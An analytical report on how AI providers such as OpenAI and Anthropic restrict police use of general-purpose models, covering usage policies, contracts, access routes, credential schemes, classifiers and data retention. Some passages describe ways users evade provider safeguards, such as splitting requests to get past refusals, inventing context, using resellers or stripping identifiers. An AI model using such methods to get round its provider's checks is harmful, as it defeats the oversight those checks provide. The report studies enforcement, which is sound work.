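# Restricting the use of general-purpose AI models in a named sector: what model providers can detect and enforce

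## What it means to keep a general-purpose model out of a sector

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software, translating or summarising records. The provider, the company that develops the model and offers access to it, usually sells the same model to hospitals, law firms, shops and police forces. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with the model, and make them binding through their terms of service. Most of these rules concern particular activities, but some cover a whole industry or public function. For example, since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required anyone using its services for law enforcement, national security or intelligence purposes to have the company's review and approval.

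Such a rule is easier to write than to carry out. A maker of police radios can control who gets them by choosing its customers, but a language model has no police component that its developer could leave out of the general version. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that a model trained on broad data can in principle generate any type of content. For example, a model uses the same skill to summarize a witness statement and the minutes of a parish council.

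### Why a provider would turn a sector away

The law sometimes requires providers to enforce restrictions on use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Klyman describes, oblige providers to act against customers who use their services illegally by warning them, limiting functions or cutting them off. The EU's AI Act requires much less. Providers must disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the model, but they don't have to enforce those policies under the Act. A government could also order a provider to refuse a particular class of customer, and someone outside the company would then want to see the results.

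Limiting liability is a less openly stated motive. Klyman compared the April 2024 policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. More than 40 concerned potentially illegal content, which Klyman reads as a sign that developers want to reduce their legal exposure. Even an unenforced policy helps with this, because it shifts responsibility for a bad outcome towards the customer who broke the rule. A provider that cares only about liability may therefore be content with a written rule and some visible effort to enforce it.

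OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* gives reasons based on harm and ethics for limiting police and security work: government use of AI can concentrate state power, reduce human judgement in consequential decisions and amplify the damage from official mistakes. The company rules out support for mass domestic surveillance and for systems that decide on their own whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. The same document also contains the best argument against excluding the police altogether. OpenAI holds that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than a small group of private actors. It also accepts that police can use AI to protect people from coercion and exploitation. As a compromise, it approves uses case by case.

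Providers differ in which uses they prohibit, and some have changed their policies. Nine of the developers in Klyman's sample, all start-ups, prohibited political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line barring "military and warfare" uses, to allow partnerships with armed forces.

### Sector, use and content restrictions

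A sector restriction, such as a ban on police use, bars or limits use by or for a named industry or public function, whatever the task. A use restriction bars an activity, such as facial recognition, no matter who carries it out. A content restriction bars a kind of output, such as weapon designs, no matter who asks for it or why.

The three differ in where a provider has to look for evidence of a breach. With weapon designs, most of the evidence is in the conversation. A reviewer can judge a request for the dimensions of a shaped charge, and the model's answer, without knowing the customer's employer. A provider can also look for signs of facial recognition in its traffic, such as photographs of faces arriving in bulk with requests to match them, but some versions of the rule depend on facts outside the traffic. For example, OpenAI prohibits facial recognition databases that lack the consent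 of the people in them, and a provider can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented.

A conversation that breaches a sector restriction may contain no evidence of the breach. For example, someone might upload a two-page statement from a witness who saw a van hit a cyclist, and ask for a five-point summary with any inconsistencies marked. The sender could be a detective, a claims handler at an insurer, a journalist, a defence solicitor or a law student with a practice exercise, and a good answer would be the same for all of them. If the restricted sector is policing, the forbidden request differs from the permitted ones only in the sender's job and what the sender means to do with the summary. The text sometimes contains a clue, such as a crime reference number or a police force's own template, but the insurer's copy of the statement may carry the same number, and a detective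 can delete it in seconds.

Anthropic has largely avoided the problem by prohibiting specific activities rather than categorically excluding any industry. Its *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), prohibits predictive policing and suggesting whom to arrest or charge, among other activities, but expressly allows legal research by law enforcement agencies. A detective may ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to explain a point of case law, but not whether to charge a suspect. Under OpenAI's rule, a detective working on a case would need approval for either request.

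The broader rule covers harmful police uses that nobody thought to list, and it gives the provider a chance to ask questions before the work starts. But it also prohibits harmless work. Anthropic had this problem in politics, where it once prohibited all campaign and lobbying content. In its 2025 *Usage Policy update*, the company reported that users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses.

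### The parties and the routes of access

A provider often has no direct dealings with the person who finally uses its model. For example, 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like* (2024) described how a product called Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to turn audio from a police officer's body camera into the first draft of a report. Axon, a police equipment company, built Draft One on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). OpenAI was the provider. Microsoft was an intermediary, a firm that passes on access to a provider's model. Axon was the deployer, the business that builds the model into its own product or work, and the police officer was the end user.

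Police work can reach a model by at least seven routes:

- The provider's own app. An officer opens ChatGPT or Claude in a browser or on a phone, perhaps with a personal account, and types.
- The provider's API (application programming interface), a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives the answers. A police force's IT department could write a tool this way.
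- A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Azure, which offers models alongside its other computing services. The provider may see very little here: under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the access technology for Bedrock and Vertex AI does not in general open customers' inputs or outputs to Anthropic.
- A reseller or a model router. A router gives its customers one account and forwards each request to any of several providers' models.
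- A product with the model inside, such as Draft One. The officer may not know whose model it is.
- A closed government network, where the provider installs its model under a negotiated contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which covers work for the US military, limits domestic law-enforcement use to what the law allows and places security-cleared OpenAI engineers with the customer. In its principles OpenAI concedes that its visibility in highly sensitive settings may be limited.
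- Downloaded weights. Some developers publish a model's parameters, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own machines. The developer then receives no traffic. Klyman adds that the licences may be hard to enforce, partly because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights at all.

A ban that works on one access route can fail on another. If OpenAI closed a police analyst's ChatGPT account, the analyst could open an account with a model router the same day.

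### How a provider enforces a restriction

The oldest of providers' four means of enforcement is the contract. It can include flow-down clauses, which oblige a customer to impose the provider's rules on its own customers. Providers can also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice familiar from banking, to verify a customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose. They may then run a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted customers models or functions that others do not get.

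The remaining two are usage-context classifiers, which work on traffic, and control of intermediaries, which works on supply. A usage-context classifier automatically infers from conversations or account data what work a model is doing and in which sector. Control of intermediaries means choosing who may pass on access to a model and on what terms. OpenAI moved toward this in November 2026, when it began requiring prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into an application does not need this approval.

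Any provider that restricts a sector has to define it, detect users who may belong to it, decide whether each one is breaking the rule, act on violations, and hear appeals. Police use complicates nearly every step. The phrase "law enforcement purposes" clearly covers a detective investigating a burglary. It less clearly covers a tax inspector, a university's campus police, a private laboratory that tests drugs for a prosecutor, or the clerk who writes a police force's job adverts. Because the phrase refers to the purpose of the use and not to the user's employer, it might cover a private investigator who helps the police but not the clerk.

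The text of a request may not reveal that it is for police work, and it never shows whether OpenAI has approved the use, so OpenAI can't enforce the restriction from the text alone. An approved police force and an unapproved one can send identical requests. OpenAI's exceptions may also apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. A force with permission to translate interviews could start using the model to rank suspects, and OpenAI would need to notice the change in an account it had already approved.

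Providers have a range of penalties. Anthropic, for example, may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. OpenAI lets customers appeal. Appeals matter more for a sector rule than for most other rules, because the most likely error is mistaking a journalist or an insurer for a police officer, and the customer has the evidence that would correct it.

### Unapproved police use as a test case

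Unapproved police use is a good test of sector restrictions because officers already use ordinary chatbots, often without their superiors' knowledge. Two incidents from 2025 illustrate what a provider would have to detect. Neither breached OpenAI's approval rule, which was introduced later.

*ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) describes a footnote in a court opinion by Sara Ellis, a US federal judge. Ellis wrote that body camera footage showed an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images, and asking it to compile the narrative for a report. The reports at issue concerned the use of force, and Ellis thought the practice might explain why they were inaccurate. A provider with access to that conversation would have had considerable evidence that the user worked in law enforcement, since few other people ask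 for such a narrative.

In the British case, almost nothing in the query would have identified it as police work. In September 2025 an intelligence manager at West Midlands Police used Microsoft's assistant Copilot to find out when the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham that never took place, and the error ended up in the papers that informed a decision to ban the club's supporters from a game in Birmingham. Any football fan might have asked Copilot the same question, so a classifier that flagged it as police work would probably flag a great many supporters too.

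The force did no better at detecting it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Chief Constable Guildford (2026) wrote that the search took place on 5 September 2025 and that he learned of it only on 9 January 2026. Before then, he had repeatedly denied to Parliament that AI was involved, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. If a KYC check had asked the force whether it used AI for intelligence work, the force might have sincerely given a false answer.

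A provider also cannot rely on police rules to keep officers from using its model. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, searched for American guidance on officers' use of unapproved tools, such as a free chatbot on a personal phone, and found no rule for police above the agency level. The June 2026 version of the FBI's security policy for criminal justice data has no rule on generative AI. Some agencies have written their own rules. Illinois State Police, for example, forbids its staff to enter criminal justice information into public AI systems.

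### What would count as working

People who disagree about whether such restrictions work often have different kinds of user in mind. Honest customers are the easiest to influence. A clear rule and a form to fill in may be enough for a police force whose procurement office reads the terms before it buys. Klyman expects usage policies to limit the behaviour of corporate users, who are wary of legal risk, but to do little to change that of the average individual.

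That leaves the careless user, who has not read the policy or does not think it applies to a quick question. The immigration agent and the intelligence manager seem to have been careless users, though nobody has established what either knew about the rules. Careless users do not disguise their use, so a provider can catch some of them if it can see the traffic and the traffic contains clues.

Determined users can try to get around the restriction by lying at sign-up, stripping names and reference numbers from documents, buying through a reseller or having a contractor hold the account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses misuse in general, and aims to make access to dangerous capabilities difficult or unappealing for bad actors by monitoring use and limiting access to vetted groups and uses. That aim concerns severe harms such as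 biological attacks, where one success could be a catastrophe. Most unapproved police summaries don't carry that risk, and a provider could reasonably call its rule a success even if some of them slipped through. It would have less reason to do so if the user were a secret police force compiling lists of dissidents, which is also the kind of user most likely to put effort into evading the rule.

None of these standards means much without a count of the people wrongly refused. A provider could stop nearly all police use of its model to summarise witness statements by refusing that task to everyone, but insurers, solicitors and reporters would lose it too. Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only the provider's own models. OpenAI can try to keep its models out of a police station, but it cannot stop the force from downloading another developer's. That may be enough for a provider worried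 about its liability or its conscience, but for anyone concerned about what the police do with AI, it depends on how much worse the substitute is.

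## What usage policies and contracts forbid, and how far they bind

OpenAI's approval rule for police work partly restores a method that the company gave up in 2022. The changelog below its usage policies starts in February 2021, when outside developers reached its models through an API and the company judged their applications case by case. The rules were so specific that one early entry disallowed generators of tweets and Instagram posts. By November 2021, OpenAI also had a list of uses that it would almost always approve.

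Review before launch suits a sector restriction because the developer has to explain what the product is for before anyone can use it. But it is slow, and someone at the provider has to read every submission. OpenAI dropped it in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, the company stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, with too many users for any team to vet individually. A provider that only monitors use, however, loses the developer's account of the product's purpose and has to rely on traffic, which often contains no sign of the sector.

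### OpenAI's rules for police

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and on content, and gave more specific guidance for industries it considered high risk. In October 2025 it adopted a single set of policies for all its products. Under these policies, customers needed OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work but not for ordinary police work, such as summarizing a witness statement. Law enforcement appeared only in a list of sensitive areas where customers could not automate high-stakes decisions without human review.

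Since 20 November 2026 the detective does. OpenAI has also widened the rule on human review from decisions to "actions", which include transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights or safety. A police report sent to a prosecutor might count. It also bans customers from using its services for real-time biometric identification in public spaces, or to predict from personal traits or profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. Both bans resemble those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, though OpenAI does not limit them to Europe.

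It is hard to say how many police forces the new approval rule affects. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says the change incorporates the company's existing national security principles and their approval requirements. It adds that existing agreements, including any express permissions in them, continue to apply. A police supplier with an older contract may therefore already have permission, and nobody outside the two companies could tell.

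OpenAI's clause on professional advice shows another way to write a sector rule. OpenAI now bars customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The October 2025 wording covered providing such advice in general. The new wording clearly does not cover a tenant who asks ChatGPT about an eviction notice, but it does cover a company that sells automated legal advice to tenants. Such a company is also much easier to find, because it has to advertise. OpenAI could write a police restriction that applies to vendors in the same way, but that restriction would not cover the immigration agent who pastes images into ChatGPT.

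### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic once restricted law enforcement as a sector. Its June 2024 policy barred every official law enforcement application at local, state or national level, with some exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work, such as training, call centre support, accounting and document summaries, and to analyse data in the search for missing persons. It isn't obvious whether they could use it to summarise a witness statement, because document summaries were allowed as back-office work, but few detectives would call a live investigation back-office work.

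In August 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that the exceptions had sometimes made it difficult to tell which uses it permitted. It rewrote the section and said the permissions themselves were unchanged. In 2024 Anthropic banned any police use it had not exempted, but its policy of 12 November 2026, which does not categorically exclude any industry, allows police any use it does not prohibit. Some of the prohibitions are broad, covering any law enforcement application that impairs people's liberty or human rights and any suggestion about whether to investigate someone. A detective could have Claude mark the inconsistencies in a statement, but would break the rule by asking whether they justified opening a case against someone.

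Anthropic sets conditions on the use of Claude in other sectors. It lists eleven high-risk areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. When a customer uses Claude to make a recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and the customer must tell the individual that AI played a part.

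Under these rules, the insurer with the cyclist's witness statement has no extra duty when Claude summarises the statement for internal use. If Claude recommends rejecting the claim, a qualified claims handler has to review the recommendation. If Claude recommends paying, the insurer can skip the review where the law permits. Anthropic cannot see most of this. Its servers receive the statement and return a recommendation, and the traffic looks the same whether a claims handler then reads the recommendation properly or just clicks through it.

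Policing is not among the eleven areas, because Anthropic does not allow its models to be used to suggest arrests, even with human review. OpenAI requires human review for law enforcement and can approve police uses case by case. On paper, a police force would therefore have a better chance of using OpenAI's models to help decide whom to charge, but less trouble using Anthropic's for routine summaries.

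Neither company's published policy contains all its rules. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's exceptions may likewise rest on written terms with a particular partner. Klyman warned in 2024 that under such arrangements the developer and its client know what the client is allowed to do, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy applies.

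A force that disliked both sets of rules could also choose another provider with fewer restrictions. Klyman found 69 distinct prohibitions in Anthropic's policy in April 2024, 46 in OpenAI's, and six in the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited surveillance. These counts are more than two years old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since.

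### How a contract controls use

Suppose a software company signs up for a provider's API to build a tool that summarises witness statements for insurers, and a year later starts selling the tool to police forces. The provider forbids police use without approval. How it can respond to the sales depends largely on the terms it wrote at the start.

If the contract states the tool's purpose, the provider can easily argue that the company broke it. For example, the company may have promised to serve insurers, while its customer list shows that it also serves the police. Without a stated purpose, the provider has to argue about whether a summary counts as a law enforcement purpose. The provider can also check a stated purpose later, for example against the company's website.

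The provider has no agreement with the police forces that buy the tool. A flow-down clause partly makes up for this by requiring the software company to put the provider's restrictions into its own contracts. A force that misuses the tool then breaks its contract with the software company. The provider can demand that the company act, and can end the company's access if it refuses, but it usually can't pursue the force itself. Longer chains of contracts make enforcement slower and less certain. With Axon's Draft One, a restriction from OpenAI would have had to pass through Microsoft and Axon to reach a police force, and then through the force's own rules to reach the officer. Microsoft, Axon or the force could have worded it more loosely or left it in an appendix.

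Audit rights allow the provider, or an accountant acting for it, to inspect the customer's records. For a sector restriction, this is probably the most valuable term in the contract, because invoices and customer lists contain facts that are missing from the traffic. Customers have good reasons to resist audits, since their records may include other people's confidential information. In police work, that could mean criminal justice data that outsiders have no right to see. Audits also cost money, so a provider could afford to audit a few dozen large partners but not millions of small accounts.

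Suspension is much quicker, since the provider needs no court order to stop answering requests. In June 2024 Anthropic said it might suspend or terminate access if it learned that a customer had violated the policy. Now it can act if it suspects that a customer may have done so. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Terms like these let a provider act when a classifier flags a customer's traffic, without first confirming a violation. The software company could therefore lose access because its traffic looked like police work, even while it still served only insurers, and would then have to win an appeal to regain it.

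A company whose contract is terminated can try to return under another name. Anthropic forbids customers to get around a ban by using a different account, or to provide access to anyone it has banned. These rules give Anthropic grounds to remove a returning customer, but it must first recognise that customer.

Damages are a weak threat here. Courts generally award them to compensate for the claimant's loss, and a police force that pays for its summaries causes the provider no loss it could easily quantify. Any harm from the summaries falls on a suspect or witness outside the contract. The parties can agree on a fixed sum in advance, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce it if it amounts to a penalty. An indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover third-party claims, is more useful to a provider worried about liability. Klyman notes that Meta's Llama licences include one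 for any claim arising from the use or distribution of the model.

### Where contracts stop binding

Anthropic states that its usage policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude, but a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. A police officer who opens a report-writing tool has at most accepted the vendor's terms, and may not have accepted any if the force's IT department installed the tool. If the officer uses a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI has a contract with the officer but not with the force. OpenAI can close the account, but only the officer loses access.

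Proving a violation is expensive when the customer disputes it. The provider has to establish the customer's purpose, and the best evidence of that is in the customer's files. Some business customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing, so it may not even have the request it objected to. The provider would also be spending money to lose a paying customer. Few providers are likely to go to court over routine summaries when they can suspend the account.

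OpenAI's ban on using its models to train competing ones runs to several paragraphs and is written to prevent evasion. It covers work that a customer does for another party or through someone acting on the customer's behalf, and it applies even to a customer who never trains the resulting model. By contrast, OpenAI's rule on police use is a single line. A contractor who summarises statements for a police force probably does so for "law enforcement purposes", but OpenAI has not said so explicitly, and a contractor who wanted the work could read the rule differently.

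Cloud platforms that distribute models from many developers have to deal with many usage policies. In 2024 Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared their policies on all 127 prohibitions and found that Anthropic's matched each of the other six on less than 60 per cent of them. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have needed different filters for different models, and Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built such filters.

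OpenAI has argued that usage policies are not enough. When it described its contract with the US military, it criticised other AI labs for relying mainly on such policies and stressed that it would keep control of its own technical safeguards.

### Licences on open weights

A developer that publishes its weights has little besides a licence to restrict how they are used. The 12 developers in Klyman's survey of 30 that published theirs prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for the others. Klyman offers several explanations, including that standard licences contain long lists of restrictions and that a developer gives up less by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban against individual users anyway.

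Even if copyright covers model weights, developers may be unable to enforce these licences against people who receive a model from a licensee. Klyman cites an argument that under Responsible AI Licences, a common family of licences with use restrictions, licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against those recipients, and the developer cannot sue them. If a consultancy adapted such a model and gave it to a police force, the developer might have no claim against the force. As of April 2024, no developer had tested the restrictions in court, and few people were employed to enforce them.

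Companies may comply with an unenforced restriction out of legal caution, and vague wording then leaves them unsure what it covers. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred uses related to operating heavy machinery, among other activities that risk death or injury, without defining the term. In Klyman's view, a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have breached the licence. A firm with careful lawyers might have chosen another model, while a careless firm would have carried on, so an unenforced restriction most burdens the users who gave the developer least reason to worry.

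Some open models come with no use restrictions. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B, and xAI released Grok-1, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. DeepSeek used the similarly permissive MIT licence for R1 in 2025. A police force that runs one of these models on its own machines is not bound by a provider's usage policy.

### What an exclusion does under the EU AI Act

European law gives providers another reason to write an exclusion into their terms. The AI Act puts heavy duties on the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before sale. Annex III lists several police uses as high-risk, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A police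 supplier that turned a general assistant into a tool for weighing witness evidence would therefore take on those duties in place of the assistant's original maker.

The original maker must normally still cooperate with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and assistance that the new provider can reasonably expect. Article 25 lifts this obligation if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the maker's terms can therefore save it real work, and Article 25 does not require the maker to look for customers who ignore the ban.

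Neither OpenAI's approval rule nor Anthropic's policy clearly excludes high-risk uses for the purposes of Article 25 of the EU AI Act. OpenAI requires police to ask first but doesn't refuse them outright. Anthropic's eleven areas overlap with the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III on hiring, credit and public benefits, but Anthropic permits all of these on conditions. Article 25 also concerns AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, whereas an API customer receives access to a model. Article 53 separately requires a model's provider to give documentation to companies that build on the model, even if the provider excludes high-risk uses.

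The two sets of duties also have different start dates. The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2026, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk systems in Annex III. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, so a police supplier's duties may begin later than the 2024 text states.

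### What companies disclose about enforcement

Providers publish what they forbid, but it is much harder to find out what they do about violations. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index examined ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. By May 2024, 10 of 14 companies disclosed some high-level details of enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Some of that improvement probably came from a change of method, because the researchers had started asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information.

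The 2025 edition has no figure directly comparable to the earlier three in ten. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed who may use the model, what for, how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. All 13 disclosed the permitted users and uses, but only Anthropic scored on all five points. Meta scored only on those first two, so it disclosed neither how it enforces its policy nor how often. OpenAI and five other companies each scored on one further point, so none of them can have disclosed both. At most six of the 13 therefore did. The researchers also dropped their questions about justifications and appeals, which matter most to users a provider has misidentified, such as a journalist mistaken for a police officer.

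Partnership on AI later reviewed a partly different group of 13 providers. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use these models, but not how common harms and serious incidents are (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). It rated the reporting of incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest.

None of these counts separates sector restrictions from other rules, and a company can describe its enforcement process in detail without ever having caught a police force breaking its rules. In its disclosure for the 2024 index, Google reported taking no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. It is hard to believe that nobody broke the rules of a service that size. Google may have missed the violations or dealt with them under another policy, and its list of prohibited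 uses doesn't show which.

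## What a provider can infer in principle

A provider can enforce a contract only if it detects a breach. Few police forces will report their own breaches, so the provider has to infer from prompts, account details and payments who is using its model and for what. Better classifiers would help, but they would not remove some limits that come from logic and arithmetic.

### Context that a user can invent

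*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates that dilemma with an example from virology. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A safety system that reads only the question has to treat both people alike, so it either refuses the researcher or helps the attacker.

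Attackers can get around a model's refusals by splitting a request into smaller ones. A model will probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but it may answer a series of mundane questions that together give the same information. A detective doesn't need to split requests deliberately, because much police work already consists of mundane requests, such as summarising a statement or translating a letter.

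Some safety systems try to infer the missing context from the wording of the request or from earlier messages. Wybitul points out that this evidence is weak because the user wrote all of it. A detective can type "I handle claims for an insurer" above a witness statement, and the model has no way to check the claim. Making the model harder to trick doesn't solve this, because even a model that never broke its rules could not verify who was typing.

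The argument applies mainly to determined users. Careless users, such as the immigration agent who used ChatGPT, give honest context, but a provider can't tell from the text whether a user is careless or determined.

### Credentials in place of guesses

Wybitul's remedy is to get the context from a source the user doesn't control. The provider works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and decides what a user must prove to receive each one. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then checks each answer against the categories. If the user lacks the required credential, the system can refuse and name it. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange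 and review the answer before releasing it.

Verifying credentials is clearly an improvement for requests that the provider now refuses, since it gives legitimate users a way to get an answer. But requiring credentials for knowledge that is now freely available would add friction. Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every query about pathogens would add friction to about 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Wybitul cites a figure of about 0.5% for queries wrongly refused by one existing set of safety classifiers.

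The 0.85% comes from a keyword search of a dataset published by Anthropic, which contains a million anonymised Claude conversations grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "microb" or "immune", and left out those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric". A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%. The conversations came from the Free and Pro plans, so the estimate leaves out companies that use the API, perhaps including many of the laboratories the rule would affect most. The estimate is also an average over all queries, so it is a poor guide to the needs of a virologist, who might need the certificate for half a day's work.

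Wybitul presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and acknowledges its gaps. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, which would shut out legitimate researchers there. The scheme ties real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Nobody has tested any of the proposed classification methods on risk categories like these.

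One of those methods would store each category of knowledge in a separate module inside the model. An outside check would stop the answer if the virology module became active for a user without authorisation, and an attacker who kept the module inactive would lose access to the knowledge too. This is a clever idea for virology, but it wouldn't help with police work, which has no comparable body of knowledge to separate. For example, a module that summarised witness statements would also be needed to summarise other documents.

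A more basic problem with using credentials to enforce sector restrictions is that restricted users have no reason to show them. A virologist wants the system to recognise a biosafety certificate because it unlocks an answer, but a detective in an unapproved force gains nothing by showing a warrant card. Other users can't fill the gap by proving that they are not police officers, because nobody issues a credential for that. The provider could require proof of identity from everyone, which Wybitul estimates would cost under $2 per user, but a passport doesn't show the holder's employer or the purpose of their next request.

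OpenAI could use credentials to verify the accounts of forces it has approved, but it would still have the larger task of detecting forces that use its models without asking for approval.

### What reaches the provider on each route

To notice them, a provider must have evidence and keep it long enough to use it. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a 30-day retention requirement for Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Google's cloud platform keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models.

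Zero data retention removes some of this evidence, and the table shows how much on each route.

| Route | What the provider can see | How long logs last | What zero data retention removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Prompts, answers, account details, billing on paid plans | On Claude's business plans, until someone deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Nothing: ChatGPT's consumer plans and Claude's chat apps are not eligible |
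| Provider's API | Prompts, system instructions, answers, account details, billing | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default. Anthropic: 30 days for Fable and Mythos | Stored prompts, instructions and answers, but not account or billing data |
| Cloud platform, with the cloud company handling the data | Little or none of the traffic; the cloud company sees it instead | Google: 90 or 60 days, per Ansari | Depends on the cloud company's terms |
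| Cloud platform, with the provider handling the data | Much the same as on the API | Same as on the provider's API | Same as on the API |
| Reseller or router | Prompts, and the reseller's account and billing; the end customer only if the reseller names it | Same as on the API or cloud platform the reseller uses | Stored text, but not a registered customer's profile |
| Product with the model inside | Prompts, system instructions and the deployer's account, but usually not the end user's | Same as on the API or cloud platform the deployer uses | Stored text |
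| Closed government network | Whatever the contract allows, possibly nothing | Set by contract | Depends on the contract |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | No logs | Nothing to remove |

System instructions are the standing directions that a developer sends to the model with each request. They may be the best evidence of a customer's sector on the API. If a vendor uses them to tell the model to help police officers write reports, the provider can identify the sector without reading anything the officers type.

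A model provider may be able to see customer traffic in one product on a cloud platform but not in another. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one where Anthropic handles the data and one where Google does. Amazon customers can similarly choose between Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data, and Bedrock, where Amazon does. A police supplier could therefore keep Anthropic from seeing its traffic by choosing a different product from the same cloud company. The cloud company would still see the traffic and could run its own checks. Ansari notes that Google already scans images sent to Claude on its platform for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

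Anthropic partly addresses the problem of resold access by letting a platform register its end customers, so that each request identifies the customer it is for. Anthropic's *User Profiles* documentation describes profiles that can record whether a customer uses the platform's own product or buys resold access to Claude. Anthropic can approve a profile or withdraw its approval. But the customer's real-world name is optional and comes from the platform, so a reseller could leave out the name of a police force or supply a false one.

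Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention agreements. If its systems flag a conversation, it may also keep the text for up to two years, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. A provider could therefore run a classifier for police work on each request as it arrived and store only the score. It could then count how often an account's requests looked like police work, but it might have no text to settle a dispute about the count.

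Under zero data retention, a provider mostly loses the ability to read requests together. It can infer little about a sender from one summary of a witness statement, but a great deal from three hundred in a month from the same account, mixed with interview plans and custody records. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the same problem in security, where requests that each look like ordinary research may together reveal a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, until recently, the company's checks on zero-retention traffic judged each interaction alone.

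Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic required logs for its newest models, while OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing. In OpenAI's system, automated software looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

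Anthropic then announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, with the data in the customer's own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This suits a bank worried about stolen credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. But if use in policing were restricted, a police force would receive the alerts about its own police work. OpenAI's design would suit a sector rule better because OpenAI also gets an alert, but its staff could not read the text to check the alert unless the customer chose to share it.

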